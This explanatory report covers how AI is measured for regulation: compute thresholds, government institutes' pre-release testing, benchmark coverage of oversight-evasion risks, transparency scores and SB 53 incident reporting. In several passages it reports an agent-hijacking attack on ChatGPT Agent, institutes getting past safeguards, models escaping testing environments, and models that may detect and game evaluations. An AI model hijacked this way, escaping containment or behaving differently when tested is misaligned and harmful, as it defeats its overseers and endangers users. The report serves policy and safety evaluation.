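The case for compute is still fairly strong. A developer plans how many chips to use before training starts, so a regulator can know months ahead that a model will fall under the rules. Tests of ability come later, when the company has already spent the money and wants to release the model. Compute is also a single number that doesn't depend on a prompt or a grader. Two experts who disagree about whether a model can reason should still get similar totals from the same training records.

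| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Ability per operation keeps rising |
| Tested ability | After at least some training | Tests saturate, and models may recognise them |
| The developer's revenue | Every year | A small company can build a dangerous model |
| Number of users | After release | It misses models that a company uses only internally |
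| How much AI speeds up AI research | After months of use | The company holds nearly all the evidence |

McCandlish wants the rules to take account of what models can do and how much they speed up research, as well as the size of a training run. (Pretraining loss is another candidate, though Kaplan has shown how easily a company could raise it without making its model any worse.)

These measures work better together. A low compute threshold could be a cheap first filter, and tests of ability could then decide which models need the expensive safeguards. Developers of some harmless models would have to do extra testing and paperwork, but a high threshold can miss a dangerous model completely. The EU's system is already close to this, because developers can argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt, and the Commission can add models below it.

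A filter still fails if dangerous models become cheap enough for almost anyone to train. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing centres. Such agreements work only while training a dangerous model requires a large centre. No threshold removes this limitation, although a lower one would bring more centres under observation.

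### The government institutes

Governments can also test models themselves. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both now focus more on national security, including whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

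The institutes have tested some leading models before release. Their staff run automated tests and red-team the models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Companies sometimes give the institutes versions with weaker safeguards, or details of how the safeguards work, so that testers can look for weak points more efficiently than an outside researcher with an ordinary account, who would have to use trial and error.

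Ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. They compare methods and run joint tests, for example of how agents behave in different languages. This is useful because a score can depend heavily on the set-up, as o3-mini's did on FrontierMath, and a government with results from only one set-up could easily misjudge the model.

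Neither the British institute nor CAISI began as a regulator, and their early access to models came from voluntary agreements. A company could therefore refuse access or limit what the testers published, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

### Tests that changed something

The clearest documented effects are on safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI described how CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and websites on a person's behalf. CAISI's engineers found two new security flaws. Each looked fairly harmless on its own, but the team combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, which would let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

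The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes. Anthropic said in the same month that the institutes had found a way around its safeguards that was serious enough for the company to restructure them.

These accounts come from the companies, which like to show that they cooperate, but the accounts describe specific faults and repairs that are hard to explain as coincidence. They are much weaker evidence that the tests made the models safe overall, since fixing twelve weaknesses doesn't show how many remain. The companies didn't report that the institutes had stopped or delayed a release.

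An older example comes from facial recognition, where a 2018 research project called Gender Shades built on a dataset and a method of analysis that NIST had developed. The project found that commercial systems from several companies worked less consistently for some combinations of gender and skin type. IBM responded by updating its system to reduce the bias, according to Whittlestone and Clark. NIST later tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups.

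Some published tests have had no demonstrated effect on the developer. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. That finding is useful to a company choosing a model, but the report doesn't show that DeepSeek or customers changed anything in response.

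Cases where an institute's test led directly to a new rule are also hard to find. In November 2026, California's government recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's life and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. So, as Whittlestone and Clark might have predicted, the recommendations followed actual incidents rather than an early warning from a measurement programme.

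### Do public benchmarks test what EU law asks about?

The AI Act allows the Commission to use benchmarks to judge how capable a model is. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies by Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, gives reasons to be careful. It criticises contamination, poor construct validity, and the field's concentration on text and one-off tests. A model that passes once may behave differently after an update, or when it works with people and other software. Eriksson and colleagues want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the AI systems they test.

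*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examines how well existing benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. It used a language model to label 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the categories each one directly tested. The 13 capability categories include cyberattacks, long-term planning and the ability to evade human oversight.

Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate (make things up) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else. None of the questions tested for evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the abilities that matter most to whether people can keep control of AI.

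The zero depends partly on the labelling rule. A question counted towards an ability only if it tested that ability explicitly, so asking a model to write Python code for analysing data counted as tool use but not as cyber ability. A model that does well on hard programming tasks is presumably better at AI development too, but the study did not count this indirect evidence. Counting questions also gives a multiple-choice item the same weight as a ten-hour agent task, although the agent task can reveal much more about whether a model might escape control.

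*Measurement Without Validity* overstates its finding when it reports zero coverage across "the entire public benchmark corpus", because the study covered only a selection of widely used benchmarks. Government institutes, METR and the companies also test for some of these dangers, and they have good reasons to keep some of the details private. The study is still strong evidence that a developer can't show it has met the Code's requirements by quoting the usual public scores.

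### What companies disclose

Regulators and researchers need information that no test of a finished model can provide, such as where the training data came from. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much of this information they publish. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

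The 18-point fall doesn't show how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 index used more demanding criteria and covered a different set of companies. The new criteria gave more attention to how developers acquire data and what happens after release. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index, and several developers from the previous edition dropped out. Some companies that appeared in both editions, such as Meta, also scored much lower, but the new criteria could account for part of that too. Scoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 criteria would separate the effect of the new criteria from changes in what companies disclosed. The safest conclusion is that the average developer in late 2025 met well under half of a demanding standard.

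Reporting laws require companies to disclose information whether or not they want to. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of models above its threshold to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases, according to the National Law Review. The largest developers must also send the office assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that also cover incident reporting.

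The public won't necessarily see the reports. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from California's public records law. Companies may be more candid as a result, and a detailed report could help attackers if it were public. But outside researchers can't use the reports to check whether incidents are becoming more common, so they still depend on databases drawn largely from the news.

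The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. It also has rules on incident reporting and monitoring after release for high-risk systems, such as some that help employers choose staff. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, introduced new deadlines, as *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) mentions.

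There is much less to report on jobs. Since March 2025, New York State's form for announcing mass layoffs has asked employers whether automation or new technology contributed. Early press reports found that no company had ticked the box. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but employers also have little to gain from ticking the box and might attract bad publicity. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. This would produce more data than New York's form, but with the same weaknesses as existing counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI.

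### Does AI governance work?

Governments now have laws, institutes and reporting duties, but few measurements of whether any of these reduce harm. *Measuring Up*, a report published in May 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found "little evidence about whether governance interventions are achieving their intended aims" (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). Evaluators tend to check whether an organisation has published principles or completed a risk assessment, but seldom whether fewer people were harmed or whether those who were harmed could get a decision changed.

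A council that uses AI to detect benefit fraud could complete every required assessment and still wrongly stop payments to as many families as before. To judge whether the assessments work, researchers would have to compare wrongful decisions before and after they became compulsory, or compare councils that had to do them with similar councils that didn't. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to define what success would look like, support independent audits and keep monitoring instead of checking compliance once. It also points out that choosing the measures is a political decision. A finance ministry might judge a fraud detection system by the money it recovers, while claimants would care more about wrongful accusations.

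A similar evaluation of SB 53 would be difficult. A handful of companies build most of the models the law covers, and they sell them everywhere. If a company improves its safeguards to satisfy California, people in Texas benefit too, so Texas can't serve as a comparison. Serious incidents are also so rare that a year without one would be weak evidence that the law works.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, suggests a more modest test, treating SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn things they wouldn't otherwise have known, even before anyone can show that it has prevented harm. The report says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The two incidents that fell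 outside SB 53 show why incident reporting matters, since a law can't generate much evidence about events that companies don't have to report.

In an Issues in Science and Technology essay, Gasser and co-authors urge regulators to assume that their measurements will fail and to look for signs of failure. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, so the results did not reflect their emissions on the road. An AI developer could deliberately build a model that behaves differently when tested, or training could produce one without anyone intending it.

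Under the proposal, regulators would use multiple measures and publish them separately, because a gain in usefulness can hide a loss of safety in a single total. Evaluators with different incentives would check each other. A standing group would watch for warning signs, such as a benchmark that suddenly saturates, top models whose scores bunch together, evidence of contamination, or rising scores without better results in practice. Each major evaluation framework would expire unless somebody showed that it still worked.

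Gasser and co-authors would also require a regulator to ask why it had trusted a measure that failed. Before replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the regulator would check whether high scores had ever predicted safe behaviour, since a harder test of the wrong thing doesn't help. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI as a partial model. Under those rules, a company sets out in advance what it may change after approval and how it will check each change.

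The essay exaggerates how quickly AI systems adapt. It says that models learn from evaluations while taking them, but a model's internal connections normally stay fixed during a test. Models mostly adapt between tests, when developers train the next version, so evaluators have time to change the questions. Letting measures expire also carries a risk. If lawmakers couldn't agree on a replacement for a compute threshold, a sunset clause could leave a state with no threshold, and companies that opposed the rule would have a reason to stall.

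A review that keeps the old rule in force until a new one is ready would avoid this. To check California's threshold, the reviewers could ask developers each year how much compute went into their most capable models and count how many fell below $10^{26}$ FLOP. In 2026, this would have revealed the problem before December, when an Anthropic co-founder volunteered the information.
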